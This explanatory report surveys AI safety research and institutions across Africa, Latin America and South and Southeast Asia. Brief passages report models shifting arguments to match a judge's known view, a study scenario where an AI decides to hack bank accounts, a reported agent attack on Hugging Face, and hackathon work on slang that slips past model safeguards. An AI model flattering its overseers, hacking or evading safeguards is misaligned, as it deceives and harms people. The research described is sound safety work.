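In December 2025 Kenya led countries at the United Nations Environment Assembly to adopt a resolution on AI and the environment (The Standard, *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*). In September 2026 officials and academics met at Daystar University to discuss the latest *International AI Safety Report* (Kimaiyo, 2026, *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*).

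That same month Thigo announced that Kenya was working with other countries, including Australia and the United Kingdom, on a declaration about cooperation on AI safety, with a particular concern for protecting children. Those two countries belong to the network, so membership may have helped. But Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reports that Thigo credited a session between the Kenyan and French presidents at a summit in Nairobi with giving the subject momentum.

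Kenya also signed a joint declaration on responsible AI and research with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the signing came days after Anthropic named Kenya in a report on threats. Agreements like these could one day give Kenyan researchers better access to models or to foreign testers. So far, the clearest results of Kenya's efforts are declarations and a seat at meetings, rather than a body that tests AI systems.

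### One institute for the continent

Segun and colleagues propose a single African AI Safety Institute to lead research, testing and policy work. Joanna Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo had already argued for shared capacity in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Brookings, May 2025).

The main argument for sharing is that resources are scarce. Testing an advanced model takes specialists, computing power and, ideally, early access from the company that built it. Cape Town has a handful of people with experience of such tests, and most African countries probably have fewer, so separate national institutes would compete for them. An AI company also has more reason to answer a body that represents many countries than one that represents a small market. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) notes how little there is to build on,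 quoting the African agenda's finding that only 26.8% of the states measured showed concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability.

A shared institute would have weaknesses too. Governments would have to agree on where to put it and who pays. The institute could find a dangerous fault in a model, but only national authorities could order a bank or a ministry to stop using it. Each country would still need some officials who understand the results. A regional laboratory with small national offices might solve this, but it would need more trained people.

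Individual governments are trying other approaches. In September 2026, President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa proposed that BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, China and India, set up a mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI (Whitehead, 2026, *Ramaphosa Proposes BRICS Mechanism for Independent Scientific Evaluation of AI*). That would give South Africa partners with far more technical capacity, but most African countries are not BRICS members. Eswatini has opened a centre for AI standards, which Omelo describes as a way to help African businesses use AI responsibly and rely less on assessments from abroad (*Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*). The centre focuses on consumer protection and business use, so it would not replace an institute that tests advanced models.

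## Who does AI safety research in Latin America?

Latin America's largest AI safety community is in Buenos Aires, and there are smaller groups in Brazil, Mexico and Colombia. A Brazilian researcher who mapped the region's work on catastrophic risk in 2026 found capable students and many short projects, but no university laboratory devoted to technical AI safety. The groups' own records mostly support this, though the University of Buenos Aires comes closer to having one than that finding suggests.

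### From a first course to a paid scholarship

Eitan Sprejer and Luca De Leo founded the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), which has close ties to the University of Buenos Aires. According to BAISH's *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, a 2026 appeal for donations, the hub began in 2024 and has more than 250 members in its WhatsApp community. Its monthly social events attract 50 to 80 people, about half of them newcomers.

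BAISH's training has four stages, starting with a 13-week introductory course. Students spend two to three hours a week on the material at home, then meet on Friday afternoons to discuss it. They finish with a small project of their own, supported by a mentor. To earn a certificate, they must attend seven of the nine sessions and complete the project. They also need good English.

The second stage is a weekly workshop, described in BAISH's *AIS Research Workshop*, where students discuss a recent safety paper and then program its methods. Replication is good practice because papers often leave out small decisions that affect whether an experiment works. The workshop takes at least five hours a week, including preparation.

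Students can then join research sprints, in which small teams produce a project in a few days. Many of these are hackathons run by Apart Research, an organisation that helps newcomers do safety research. In June 2025 De Leo and five colleagues won one. They found four ways around a proposed moratorium on superintelligent AI and suggested ten amendments. In September he was on a team that came second with a toolkit for making tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks more reliable.

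The last stage is AISAR, a six-month scholarship for advanced students. BAISH's *Our Programs* lists a stipend of $600 a month for 20 hours of research a week, or about $7 an hour, plus a computing budget. Scholars work in person on topics such as interpretability, evaluations and AI oversight. Six people took part in the second half of 2025, and the hub planned to take 15 in the next round.

AISAR also runs an online seminar, which gives scholars some contact with senior researchers abroad. In *Seminario AISAR*, Martinez Suñé (2025) invited a university mailing list's subscribers to a talk by Nora Ammann, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, on a $70 million programme to build AI systems with quantitative guarantees of safety.

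The hub says it played a key role in getting five members, including directors, into full-time AI safety jobs. It also says it helped 20 members get into outside fellowships and training programmes. Some of them might have succeeded without the hub.

In 2026 BAISH's publication list had seven papers, theses and hackathon projects, all from June to November 2025. Sprejer or De Leo was an author of six, and the seventh was Joaquín Machulsky's master's thesis on AI debate. The list shows that the founders do research, but it has little evidence yet that the course and workshop turn beginners into authors. The first AISAR scholars were partway through their six months when the last project came out, so their work may not have been published yet.

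### What the Buenos Aires researchers have tested

One paper on the list is about debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. Debate relies on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) saw a problem with earlier tests of this assumption. Researchers had assigned one model the wrong answer to a factual question and treated its arguments as lies. But a model that believes the wrong answer isn't lying, and may defend it as well as its opponent defends the right one.

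The team therefore used questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, and first measured each model's position. They put 300 questions to four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They asked each question five times and then reworded it. They kept only the 145 questions on which every model's position stayed the same. The models then debated one another over three rounds, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

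The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, which supports the assumption behind debate. Two other findings suggest caution. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six model pairings. And when the team told a model that the judge disagreed with it, the model often chose to argue the judge's side, which it rarely did without that information.

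The team also asked GPT-5 to compare arguments that the same model had written for and against its own beliefs, without telling GPT-5 which were which. GPT-5 rated the arguments against the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. A polished argument may therefore be a poor sign that a model believes what it is arguing.

The judge's own views might also explain the main result. On any given question, the judge picked the same side in about 85% of the debates, whichever models were arguing, so it probably had such views, as the team acknowledges. If language models tend to share moral views, a debater could have won with its sincere position because the judge already agreed. The experiment had no human judges, who would have provided a stronger test.

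Developers use models to score other models' answers because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. In a second paper, *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) used ten of these judges, each scoring one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. They trained a small neural network to combine the ten scores and predict which answers people would prefer.

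The network explained about 58% of the variation in preferences, compared with 50% for a simple average of the judges. But adjusting the average with linear regression reached 54%, so more than half of the improvement didn't require a neural network. The learned systems had a clearer advantage when judges were unreliable. When the team made the judges too harsh or too generous, the accuracy of the simple average fell by up to 40%, while the learned systems stayed fairly stable.

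The experiment used a language model to simulate people. It played 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, and rated the answers as each of them might. The paper therefore shows that the method can predict simulated human preferences, which may differ from real ones. The judge that scored harmlessness contributed very little to the predictions, so a developer who trained a model only to satisfy these preferences could end up neglecting safety.

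María Victoria Carro, who led the debate study, has since studied how people assign responsibility when AI causes harm. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave volunteers a story in which a user asks an AI system to make money and it decides to hack bank accounts. Fifty volunteers rated the AI's causal role at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the user's at 42. In a second study, where the user had ordered the hacking, the user's rating was 82 and the AI's was 62.

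When the AI's developer was added to the story, volunteers gave the user a lower rating but did not lower the AI's. Such intuitions could influence liability cases, because courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm. But all the volunteers lived in Britain or the United States, so the results may not apply to Argentine courts.

### Is there really no university laboratory?

The 2026 map found no AI safety laboratory in Latin America. Its standard was demanding, since a laboratory had to be a university group with permanent academic posts and computing power, working on subjects such as interpretability or tests of dangerous capabilities. Without such a laboratory, the argument goes, a good weekend project rarely grows into a research programme, because nobody has the job of continuing it.

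The best counterexample is Carro's group, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Research (FAIR), at the University of Buenos Aires. BAISH describes it as a safety research organisation that works on alignment, existential risks, governance and evaluations. Six of the debate paper's 12 authors belonged to FAIR, and the study of blame shows that the group's work continued into 2026.

FAIR may still fall short of the map's standard. The two senior researchers who advised the debate project worked elsewhere, one at the Universidad Nacional del Sur in Argentina and the other at a Spanish research institute. Carro is also affiliated with the University of Genoa. Neither study needed much computing power, since one used existing models without training them and the other surveyed people. It isn't clear whether FAIR has permanent posts or the equipment for more demanding experiments.

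CONICET, Argentina's national research council, also lists a state-funded doctoral fellowship on "Building Safer AI Models through Confidence Quantification" at the computer science institute it shares with the same university. The subject is how to measure a model's confidence in its answers, which matters when a doctor, for example, has to decide whether to trust one. This is a single student's project and is closer to the broad definition of safety than to research on loss of control.

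Latin American universities do some technical safety research. In Brazil, for example, researchers at the Federal University of Goiás built MiJaBench, a test of how models respond to harmful requests in English and Portuguese. But the region still seems to lack a permanent group where a student could move from a first project to a doctorate and then a job.

BAISH can't easily fill that gap. In 2026 it had 16 volunteers with limited time, and its grants could not be used for salaries. Its directors donated the money to hire a part-time operations lead and some community managers. BAISH said the main limits on its growth were a lack of senior people and a lack of time.

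### Brazil, Mexico and Colombia

Students founded impactRIO in Rio de Janeiro in July 2023. In its first year, 26 people completed at least one of its courses on alignment and governance, according to its director's *1 year update on impactRIO*. Only about seven of them were graduates or in their final year. The rest would need several more years before they could work in the field, so the group could hardly have produced many researchers by then.

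The director could name only about five Brazilians who worked full-time on AI safety. Talented students in Rio were already doing AI research, but no adviser on campus worked on safety, which made it harder to persuade them to switch to it. The group's university also objected to its existence and temporarily withdrew all support. The director partly blamed poor communication within the university and resolved to keep all the relevant staff informed.

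The 2026 map lists two other Brazilian organisations: AI Safety Brazil, which deals with risks ranging from bias to global catastrophe, and CEGIA, which brings safety into debates on AI governance. Their work is much less publicly documented than BAISH's.

AI Safety México seems to be more active. *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* (Montalvo, Valdivia et al., 2026) describes its aim as giving students, engineers and policy specialists a place to work on problems relevant to the country. In 2026 the group ran two hackathon sites at the same time, one in Mérida. According to *About SALA AI*, members met before SALA AI, a large Latin American AI event, to discuss that year's *International AI Safety Report*. *Comunidades & Organizaciones*, a directory of the region's groups, also lists the group's courses adapted to Mexico and its VIGÍA project, which monitors the country's AI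 regulation.

In Colombia, Jose Gelves organises AI Safety Colombia and led the Bogotá site of the same hackathon. In *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, Gelves (2026) wrote that he relied heavily on AI agents to build the website and handle outreach, and that he would consider working on the community full-time if he could find the money. He dedicated the account to the memory of Fernando Avalos, the Colombian researcher who worked on the multi-judge paper with Sprejer.

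### Two programmes that closed

Two of the region's best-known programmes had closed by 2026. Condor Camp, a Brazilian talent search, ran a residential programme for university students on threats to humanity's future. The AI Futures Fellowship was an eight-week research programme at ITAM, a university in Mexico City.

Neither programme appears to have explained its closure publicly. A simple lack of money doesn't explain Condor Camp's closure very well. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $301,197 in June 2023, and Good Ventures' *Condor Camp Summer Program for Brazilian Students* (2024) records another of $652,465. The total, about $954,000, is more than the roughly $800,000 that the map estimates this funder had spent on building AI safety capacity in all of Latin America. The camp could still have closed because nobody renewed the grants.

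Staff changes may have contributed. Carmen Csilla Medina directs the Condor Initiative, which ran the camp. After the November 2024 camp in South Africa, she reported that a colleague had left for other projects. The South African partners then took on more of the organising. She didn't say that the departure threatened the programme, so this is weak evidence at most.

Even less is known about the Mexican fellowship. *Announcing the ITAM AI Futures Fellowship* (AmAristizabal and Fernandez, 2023) scheduled it for January and February 2024, when AI researchers from elsewhere would be visiting Mexico City. Each fellow would work with a mentor and usually write a research report. A programme that depends on visitors needs new funding and new mentors for each round, so it can end because nobody organises the next one.

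The Brazilian university FGV reported that Juan Belieni attended a Condor Camp edition on AI safety as a student, and that João Lucas Duim, an earlier participant, returned to help run it. Both later joined the board of a new regional network.

### LANAIS and work in Spanish

The Latin American Network for AI Safety (LANAIS) launched online on 28 June 2025. Its founders thought that the region's groups were isolated and short of money. LANAIS set out to connect them, offer career advice suited to Latin America, raise awareness of AI risks and encourage joint work. It promised a public map and database of people and organisations, and BAISH reports that the network now maintains a directory of experts.

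LANAIS lists nine board members: four from Brazil, two from Colombia, and one each from Argentina, Chile and Ecuador. Two Mexicans, Angel Tenorio and Max Pinelo, are ordinary members and also help run AI Safety México. Sharing members makes it easy for groups to exchange advice, but it also means the region's community is smaller than a list of its organisations suggests.

Three of the board members, Sprejer, Avalos and Augusto Bernardi, wrote the multi-judge paper together from Buenos Aires, Bogotá and São Paulo. LANAIS wants this kind of collaboration, but the network may not have caused it, since all three also had ties to Apart Research, which could have brought them together.

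The *LATAM Research Fellowship* was another attempt to build regional links. The plan, from late 2024, was to pair Latin Americans with experienced researchers for 12 weeks, but it is unclear whether the programme went ahead.

The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales is the main Spanish-language organisation working on global catastrophic risks. It studies Latin America but is based in Spain, so its work would be counted as European in a tally by institution. Its work is useful to Spanish-speaking officials who don't follow the English-language debate.

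### LatamGPT and the proposed Brazilian institute

LatamGPT is the region's most visible attempt to build its own AI model. CENIA, Chile's national AI centre, coordinates the project, and the Universidad de Tarapacá hosts the computers. Developers trained the model on text from the region in Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages, and made it openly available. They hope it will represent Latin American cultures better than foreign models do and reduce dependence on foreign AI companies.

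Safety was not LatamGPT's main purpose. The 2026 map found no systematic safety evaluations of the model, and no results from red-teaming or tests for dangerous capabilities. Without published safety tests, schools or ministries that adopt it would have to find its faults themselves. The project could still help safety research by giving local engineers experience in training a large model. Researchers could also study how the choice of regional text affects the model's behaviour. For most other experiments, they could use any open-weight model from abroad.

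In Brazil, two policy institutes, CEBRI and ITS Rio, have proposed an AI Safety and Opportunities Institute. It would give technical advice but not regulate companies. They designed it for a country that mostly uses advanced AI rather than building it, so it would look for benefits as well as risks. As of the 2026 map, the institute was still a proposal, with no legal mandate or budget.

The Brazilian government reportedly made a separate promise at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 to set up a safety institute focused on environmental uses of AI. That institute did not exist by the time of the map either. Brazil's main AI bill did not provide for a safety institute, though it would have been an obvious way to create one. The Senate had passed the bill, and a vote in the lower house was still pending when the map appeared. Levy Daniel (2025), in *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety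 and governance in Latin America*, considered it one of the region's most developed bills, with a section on safety that covers transparency, documentation and testing.

Levy Daniel suggested that Latin American countries could support regional institutes instead, because few can afford their own. Supporters of a shared African institute gave much the same reason. Politics would make regional institutes difficult in Latin America, because Brazil's government favoured regulating AI, while Argentina's wanted little regulation to attract investors. Regional agreements also cannot be enforced, and Levy Daniel warned that a new government can abandon what the last one signed.

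## Who does AI safety research in South and Southeast Asia?

India produces far more AI safety research than its neighbours, and it has two communities with few formal links between them. Groups such as AI Safety India prepare people to work on risks from advanced AI. Universities and civil society organisations mostly study the harms of systems already in use and work more closely with the Indian government. In Southeast Asia, much of the shared testing and guidance comes from Singapore.

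### India's two communities

The groups concerned with advanced AI started with training, as their counterparts in Nairobi and Buenos Aires did. Araújo had noticed Indian organisers using the funding crisis of 2022 to learn and plan, and in May 2024 an AI Safety Careers Course in India was open to applicants. This is evidence that training had started, but not that the course was still running in 2026 or that its students went on to do research. Some Indians in this field do their research abroad, including at least one in the first Cooperative AI fellowship in Cape Town.

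The other community has more established institutions. Balaraman Ravindran heads the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras, one of India's leading public engineering universities. Urvashi Aneja founded Digital Futures Lab, a research organisation that studies how AI affects Indian society. *Issue #32* (2026), the lab's May newsletter, mentions original research on AI and gender in India and a workshop on the risks of "small AI" as people use it in India and elsewhere in the Global South. A researcher at the lab was also due to speak about how courts in the Asia-Pacific use AI.

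The Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi compared existing and planned AI safety institutes in 11 jurisdictions, including India, Singapore, Kenya and Brazil. It warns that countries in the Global South may not be able to copy the older institutes. These countries have fewer resources and face risks, such as bias and low digital literacy, that an institute focused on advanced models might neglect.

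The two communities do overlap. Ravindran co-teaches Responsible and Safe AI Systems, a free course on NPTEL, India's national platform for online university teaching. The course covers bias and toxic output, and long-term risks such as AI systems escaping human control. Aneja attended the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in Singapore in 2026.

Joint research is much less evident. The largest alliance to come out of the university and civil society side, the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, has 15 member organisations. AI Safety India, ILINA, AI Safety South Africa and BAISH are not among them, so the division isn't limited to India.

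### The official institute

The Indian government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025, and Okolo counted that as its launch. The institute has a design and a set of research projects, but as of October 2026 the government had not formally constituted it.

Before that, the government consulted companies, academics, civil society and international bodies about what the institute should do and how it should operate, according to a written answer to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of India's parliament. It then chose a "hub and spoke" model, according to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser. The hub is part of the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme, and the spokes are universities and companies that carry out research projects using Indian data.

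This design let research start before the institute had its own staff or laboratory, but it may suit long projects better than urgent ones. If a company releases a model with worrying abilities, someone has to test it within days, and a university team funded to study bias in healthcare has no duty to do so.

The IndiaAI Mission chose eight projects in a first round and five in a second. The first eight covered subjects such as bias, privacy, explainability and tools for auditing algorithms. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, lists a project at the National Institute of Technology Raipur on bias in healthcare systems and one at IIT Roorkee that uses synthetic data to reduce bias in datasets.

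Three of the five later projects deal with deepfakes or forgery. Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI selects 5 projects to advance safe and trusted AI in country* describes a tool for spotting faked voices in real time, and another that IIT Mandi is building with Himachal Pradesh's state forensic service to detect forged video, audio and signatures. IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras are working on the third, which Tech Observer lists as Saakshya. Of the other two projects, one examines gender bias in language models that give farming advice, and the other develops tools for finding security weaknesses in generative AI.

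Most of this is safety research only in the broad sense. One exception might be IIT Jodhpur's first-round project on machine unlearning, which means altering a trained model to remove specific knowledge or abilities. The researchers want to do this with open generative models without making them worse at everything else. The same methods could remove private data or instructions for making a weapon. However, someone who downloads an open-weight model can try to train the knowledge back in.

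In October 2026 the mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, told a conference in Delhi that all 13 projects were in place and that more would follow once the institute was formally set up. Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks, says IndiaAI* (2026) also reports his view that China and the United States should not write safety rules without India. As reasons for regulation, he cited Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The official projects are mainly about bias and deepfakes, but Shrivastava was clearly also worried about advanced AI.

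At the same conference Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had "not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark", referring to benchmarks developed independently in India. Samiksha, an evaluation project by the Indian data organisation Karya, Microsoft Research and the US-based Collective Intelligence Project, had already worked with communities to test AI models in particular settings, but it had foreign partners.

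An October opinion piece, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), criticised the delays and warned that if India waited, others would decide what AI safety meant for the developing world. A week later the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI within a month. The paper was overdue on 6 December, and the ministry blamed recent developments in advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

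### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

The network is the most ambitious attempt so far to join up safety work across the Global South. It launched on 20 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi, with five founders:

- Digital Futures Lab
- CeRAI at IIT Madras
- the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa
- ITS Rio in Brazil
- International Innovation Corps

The other ten members include Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, and the Masakhane African Languages Hub. The Global Center on AI Governance also lists members from outside the Global South, including two American non-profits, the Collective Intelligence Project and roost, and Cognizant AI Lab, which belongs to an American technology company.

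Aneja argued for the network at its launch, as Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records. She said that many countries in the Global South are unlikely to have their own safety institute soon, so the international bodies that set tests and standards may overlook their concerns. She also said that civil society organisations work close to where people use AI and can find risks that laboratory tests miss.

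Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane hub, gave the example of a farming tool that might speak its advice in a male voice. In a community with a lot of violence against women, this could worsen existing tensions, especially if nobody had consulted the women who were supposed to use it. Chair said something similar had happened with an internet project. Testing whether the farming advice was correct would not reveal the problem.

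Aneja announced five projects for the first year.

| Project | Partners named at the launch | What it should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual benchmarks | Collective Intelligence Project, Karya | Tests of AI models in more languages |
| Gender and safety | GxD Hub, Global Center on AI Governance | A classification of harms, to support a database of incidents |
| Procurement | None | Evidence for governments that buy AI systems |
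| Evaluation methods | ITS Rio | Better ways to test AI, including its effects on jobs |
| Health information | None | Tests of whether AI tools help doctors and other clinicians |

Procurement may be an important way to make companies take safety seriously. Amir Banifatemi, Cognizant's chief responsible AI officer, said at the launch that companies neglect safety because "there is no penalty of not being safe". A health ministry that refused to buy any tool that failed a local test would create that penalty, even in a country with no AI law. This would work best against companies that need the contract, since a ministry in a small country has little power over the developer of a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

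None of the five projects is about loss of control or dangerous capabilities, so the network's work is AI safety in the broad sense. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said that researchers in the Global South mostly have to test models without special access from the developers, and that they lack computing power and people trained in red-teaming. These obstacles would also affect anyone in Nairobi or Chennai who wanted to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

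The network, which calls itself a civil society initiative, has close ties to the Indian government. Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission said that his team had discussed the idea with Aneja months earlier, and he promised continued support. Aneja said that India's safety institute would have a seat on the steering committee. Singh also hoped that the network would help enforce the New Delhi commitments, in which AI companies promised to share usage data and support testing in more languages. Official backing could help the network get data from companies, but it might make members slower to criticise how the Indian government uses AI.

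#### Too many networks

At the launch, Ravindran, whose centre co-founded the network, pointed out that several networks with similar aims were starting at once. He listed one in Africa for training and capacity-building, one in China on AI safety, a United Nations effort to link institutes across the Global South, and the one being launched. He also belonged to the UN network.

He worried that each would chase its own small share of the available money. A funder such as the Gates Foundation would have to decide how many to support. In their early conversations, the founders planned for the Delhi network to be a single node in the international network of safety institutes, representing countries without their own institute.

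His remedy was to choose problems that researchers can solve only by working across borders, instead of running the same study in two countries. The benchmark project fits this well because no single country has speakers of all the languages involved. Buying rules differ between governments, so the procurement project fits less well.

The crowding has since got worse. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026, a year after proposing it, and in September South Africa's president proposed a BRICS mechanism for evaluating AI. Both are for governments, but they would need many of the same experts.

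#### Progress since the launch

The network's main news since February is a planned Global South AI Safety Report, which Digital Futures Lab announced in May. Thigo had suggested such a report at the launch, with "an expansive definition of what safety is". The co-chairs are Kalika Bali, an Indian specialist in language technology, and Vukosi Marivate, a computer scientist at the University of Pretoria. They plan to publish the first edition before the AI summit in Switzerland in 2027.

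The report will examine how people in the Global South build and use AI, classify the harms that result, and identify where existing safety frameworks fall short. It should complement the *International AI Safety Report*, whose 2026 edition dropped bias and environmental impacts. In October 2026, Code Green invited researchers to a closed online session to gather evidence on mining, water use, energy and electronic waste for the new report (Code Green, 2026, *Learning Circle*).

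The network also asked the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in a submission, for more attention to the concentration of power and for independent testing, so that governments don't have to rely on companies' reports about themselves. Aneja has taken the network's concerns to a working group on safe and trusted AI, which she leads with Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The group's subjects include safety institutes, evaluations and incident reporting, according to the Global Network Initiative.

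The network was therefore still active eight months after its launch. But its announcements in May and October were about the safety report and the UN submission, and neither included results from the five projects. Benchmarks and field studies can easily take more than a year, so it will be fairer to judge the projects at the Swiss summit.

### Smaller communities in South and Southeast Asia

Nepal has a community group, AI Safety Nepal, but the country's most substantial contribution to the broader field may be *Whose fairness?*, the authorship study by a mostly Nepal-based team.

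AI Safety Asia, one of the early groups on Okolo's list, works across the region. It focuses on policy and on training officials, which makes sense because governments there are writing AI rules but few universities have safety researchers.

In the Philippines, the Manila non-profit WhiteBox Research ran a more technical programme, a 2024 fellowship that taught beginners interpretability. The subject suits a group with little money because students can learn the basic methods on a small open-weight model. It is unclear whether the programme was still running in 2026.

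In Malaysia and Indonesia, policy bodies have the clearest international links. The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy institute, is the only Southeast Asian member of the Global South Network. Indonesia belongs to the Africa–Asia AI Policymaker Network, along with India and five African countries. The Global Center on AI Governance, which runs the policymaker network's secretariat, reports that members' private discussion at the Delhi summit covered safety, infrastructure and regulation.

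These links let officials compare policies, but they don't provide researchers with a laboratory or a salary. A student in Hanoi or Jakarta who wants to work on advanced AI may still have to find a supervisor abroad.

### What Singapore does for its neighbours

In 2024, Singapore's government made an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University the country's AI Safety Institute. Singapore was the only Southeast Asian founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, so its neighbours depend on it if they want to influence the network's joint tests or learn from them early.

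In late 2024 Singapore's media and technology regulator organised a red-teaming exercise with participants from nine Asian countries, including India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam. The participants tried to make language models produce culturally biased answers, in English and in their own languages. This gave them experience of red-teaming, one of the skills that Thigo found lacking.

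Singapore also led work on a voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics for ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. ASEAN published the guide in 2024 and added advice on generative AI in 2025. A Cambodian ministry, for example, can use it to decide what to ask a supplier, but still needs someone who can judge the answers.

Singapore's AI safety institute answers first to its own government, so it can't fully replace a regional one. As chair of ASEAN in 2025, Malaysia promoted a regional AI safety network. The network could give poorer members more say in which risks to prioritize, though they would probably still rely on Singapore for much of the technical work.

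## Do online courses, hackathons and fellowships turn newcomers into researchers?

Many newcomers do their first research project through a course, hackathon or fellowship. It is unknown how many become researchers because of these programmes, since none of the best-known ones has published a study comparing the people it accepted with similar people it rejected.

The usual route starts with a free online course, followed by a local group, a weekend project and a part-time fellowship with a remote mentor. The fellowship may lead to a publication and then to paid work. Few people follow every step in order. Someone in Lusaka or Hanoi can do nearly all of this from home, but employers may want to see candidates in person before hiring them.

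### Online courses and local groups

BlueDot Impact began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. It now runs free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity, which people take in groups. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, more than 10,000 people have taken its courses, up from 400 on the first AI safety course in 2022. These totals don't show how many participants live in the Global South.

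When a course ends, a local group can give people something to do next. Kairos, an American non-profit, pays and advises students who run such groups at universities. In autumn 2025 it supported 65 organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries, while its remote research mentoring programme, SPAR, had 309 participants in 55 countries. Neither list of countries is public, but SPAR must have reached at least 44 countries where Kairos supported no student group.

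Online courses can also help local organisers. In Mexico, Montalvo and colleagues found many of the speakers and mentors for a 2026 hackathon through BlueDot's community.

### The Global South AI Safety Hackathon

From 19 to 21 June 2026, Apart Research and local organisers ran the Global South AI Safety Hackathon online and at hubs in 17 cities across Africa, Asia and Latin America. Teams had 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages on technical AI safety, AI security, responsible AI or AI governance. They submitted 216 projects.

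Jose Gelves, a political scientist who had never attended a hackathon, organised the Bogotá hub in six weeks. He received 179 applications for about 40 places and accepted around 60 people, expecting some to drop out. On Friday 33 people came, and 25 of them submitted a report.

Colombia held a national election that Sunday, which partly explains the losses. One strong applicant had to work at the polls. Gelves also thinks that dull opening talks put people off, and that he should have published a list of participants so they could find teammates.

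Gelves asked applicants what problem they wanted to work on and how they would start, and favoured those who already knew something about AI safety. Even so, most were beginners. Of the 13 who answered a survey before the event, only two had published safety research, and nine had at most taken a course or read about the field.

Two of Bogotá's 11 projects won prizes of $1,000. One was an open dataset of attacks by Colombian armed groups using modified commercial drones. The other was an attempt to find the steps in a model's reasoning that lead to a socially biased answer. Judges gave honourable mentions to a study of why models' refusals weaken when the models work as agents, and a test for bias in transitional justice, the legal process that follows an armed conflict.

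AI Safety México aimed its event at beginners. Of the 106 people who registered, 65 attended: 44 in Mérida, 18 in Guadalajara and three online. None had published or done AI safety research before. They submitted 19 projects, including a benchmark that tests whether regional Mexican slang gets past a model's safeguards. Many participants arrived expecting to build a product rather than answer a research question. The organisers noticed this during a three-hour practice session on the first day, early enough for mentors to redirect the teams.

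#### What the weekend cost

The Bogotá hub cost about $3,430, or $104 per attendee. Food was the largest item at $1,594. A rented house, where people from other cities could also sleep, cost $528. Gelves spent $329 on AI tools and $177 on LinkedIn advertisements, which brought in one application. Direct messages to professors and online communities worked far better.

In Mexico, universities and a state innovation centre provided free venues, so the event cost only about $35 per person. Neither figure includes the prizes, judging and online platform, which Apart paid for centrally, or the organisers' unpaid time. The Mexican team spent about three months preparing, and 42 organisers, speakers, judges, mentors and volunteers supported the 65 participants.

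#### How the hubs compare

Gelves published results for every hub city, using Apart's internal records and the locations that teams reported. The table shows the seven hub cities with the most projects and combines the rest. The row for teams elsewhere is the total minus the figures for all hub cities.

| Location of team | Projects | Projects in the top fifth | Share in the top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
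| New Delhi | 21 | 2 | 10% |
| Bengaluru | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| Cape Town | 14 | 3 | 21% |
| Bogotá | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Ho Chi Minh City | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Johannesburg | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| Mérida | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| Ten other hub cities | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Elsewhere | 87 | about 13 | 15% |
| All | 216 | about 43 | 20% |

Six of Bogotá's 11 projects were in the top fifth, compared with two of New Delhi's 21, but both results could be due to chance. If every project had the same one-in-five chance, a hub with 11 projects would get six or more into the top fifth about 1.2% of the time. But Bogotá had the best result of 17 hubs, and the probability that at least one hub would do so well by luck could be as high as 18%. New Delhi's result is even easier to explain by chance, since a hub with 21 average projects would have two or fewer in the top fifth nearly one time in five.

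Differences between the participants probably matter too. Bogotá turned away about two-thirds of its applicants, while Mexico welcomed beginners. One of the 19 Mexican projects reached the top fifth and four reached the top half, whereas 19 average projects would have had about four in the top fifth and nine or ten in the top half. Montalvo and colleagues reasonably point out that their participants had no research experience, but the result gives little support to their view that experience mattered less than expected.

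Gelves believes Bogotá was the only hub with expert mentors available all weekend. One was a former United Nations arms investigator, who could have been a great help to the team studying drones. But Montalvo and colleagues report that mentors in Mexico also helped teams throughout the weekend, and the results there were weaker.

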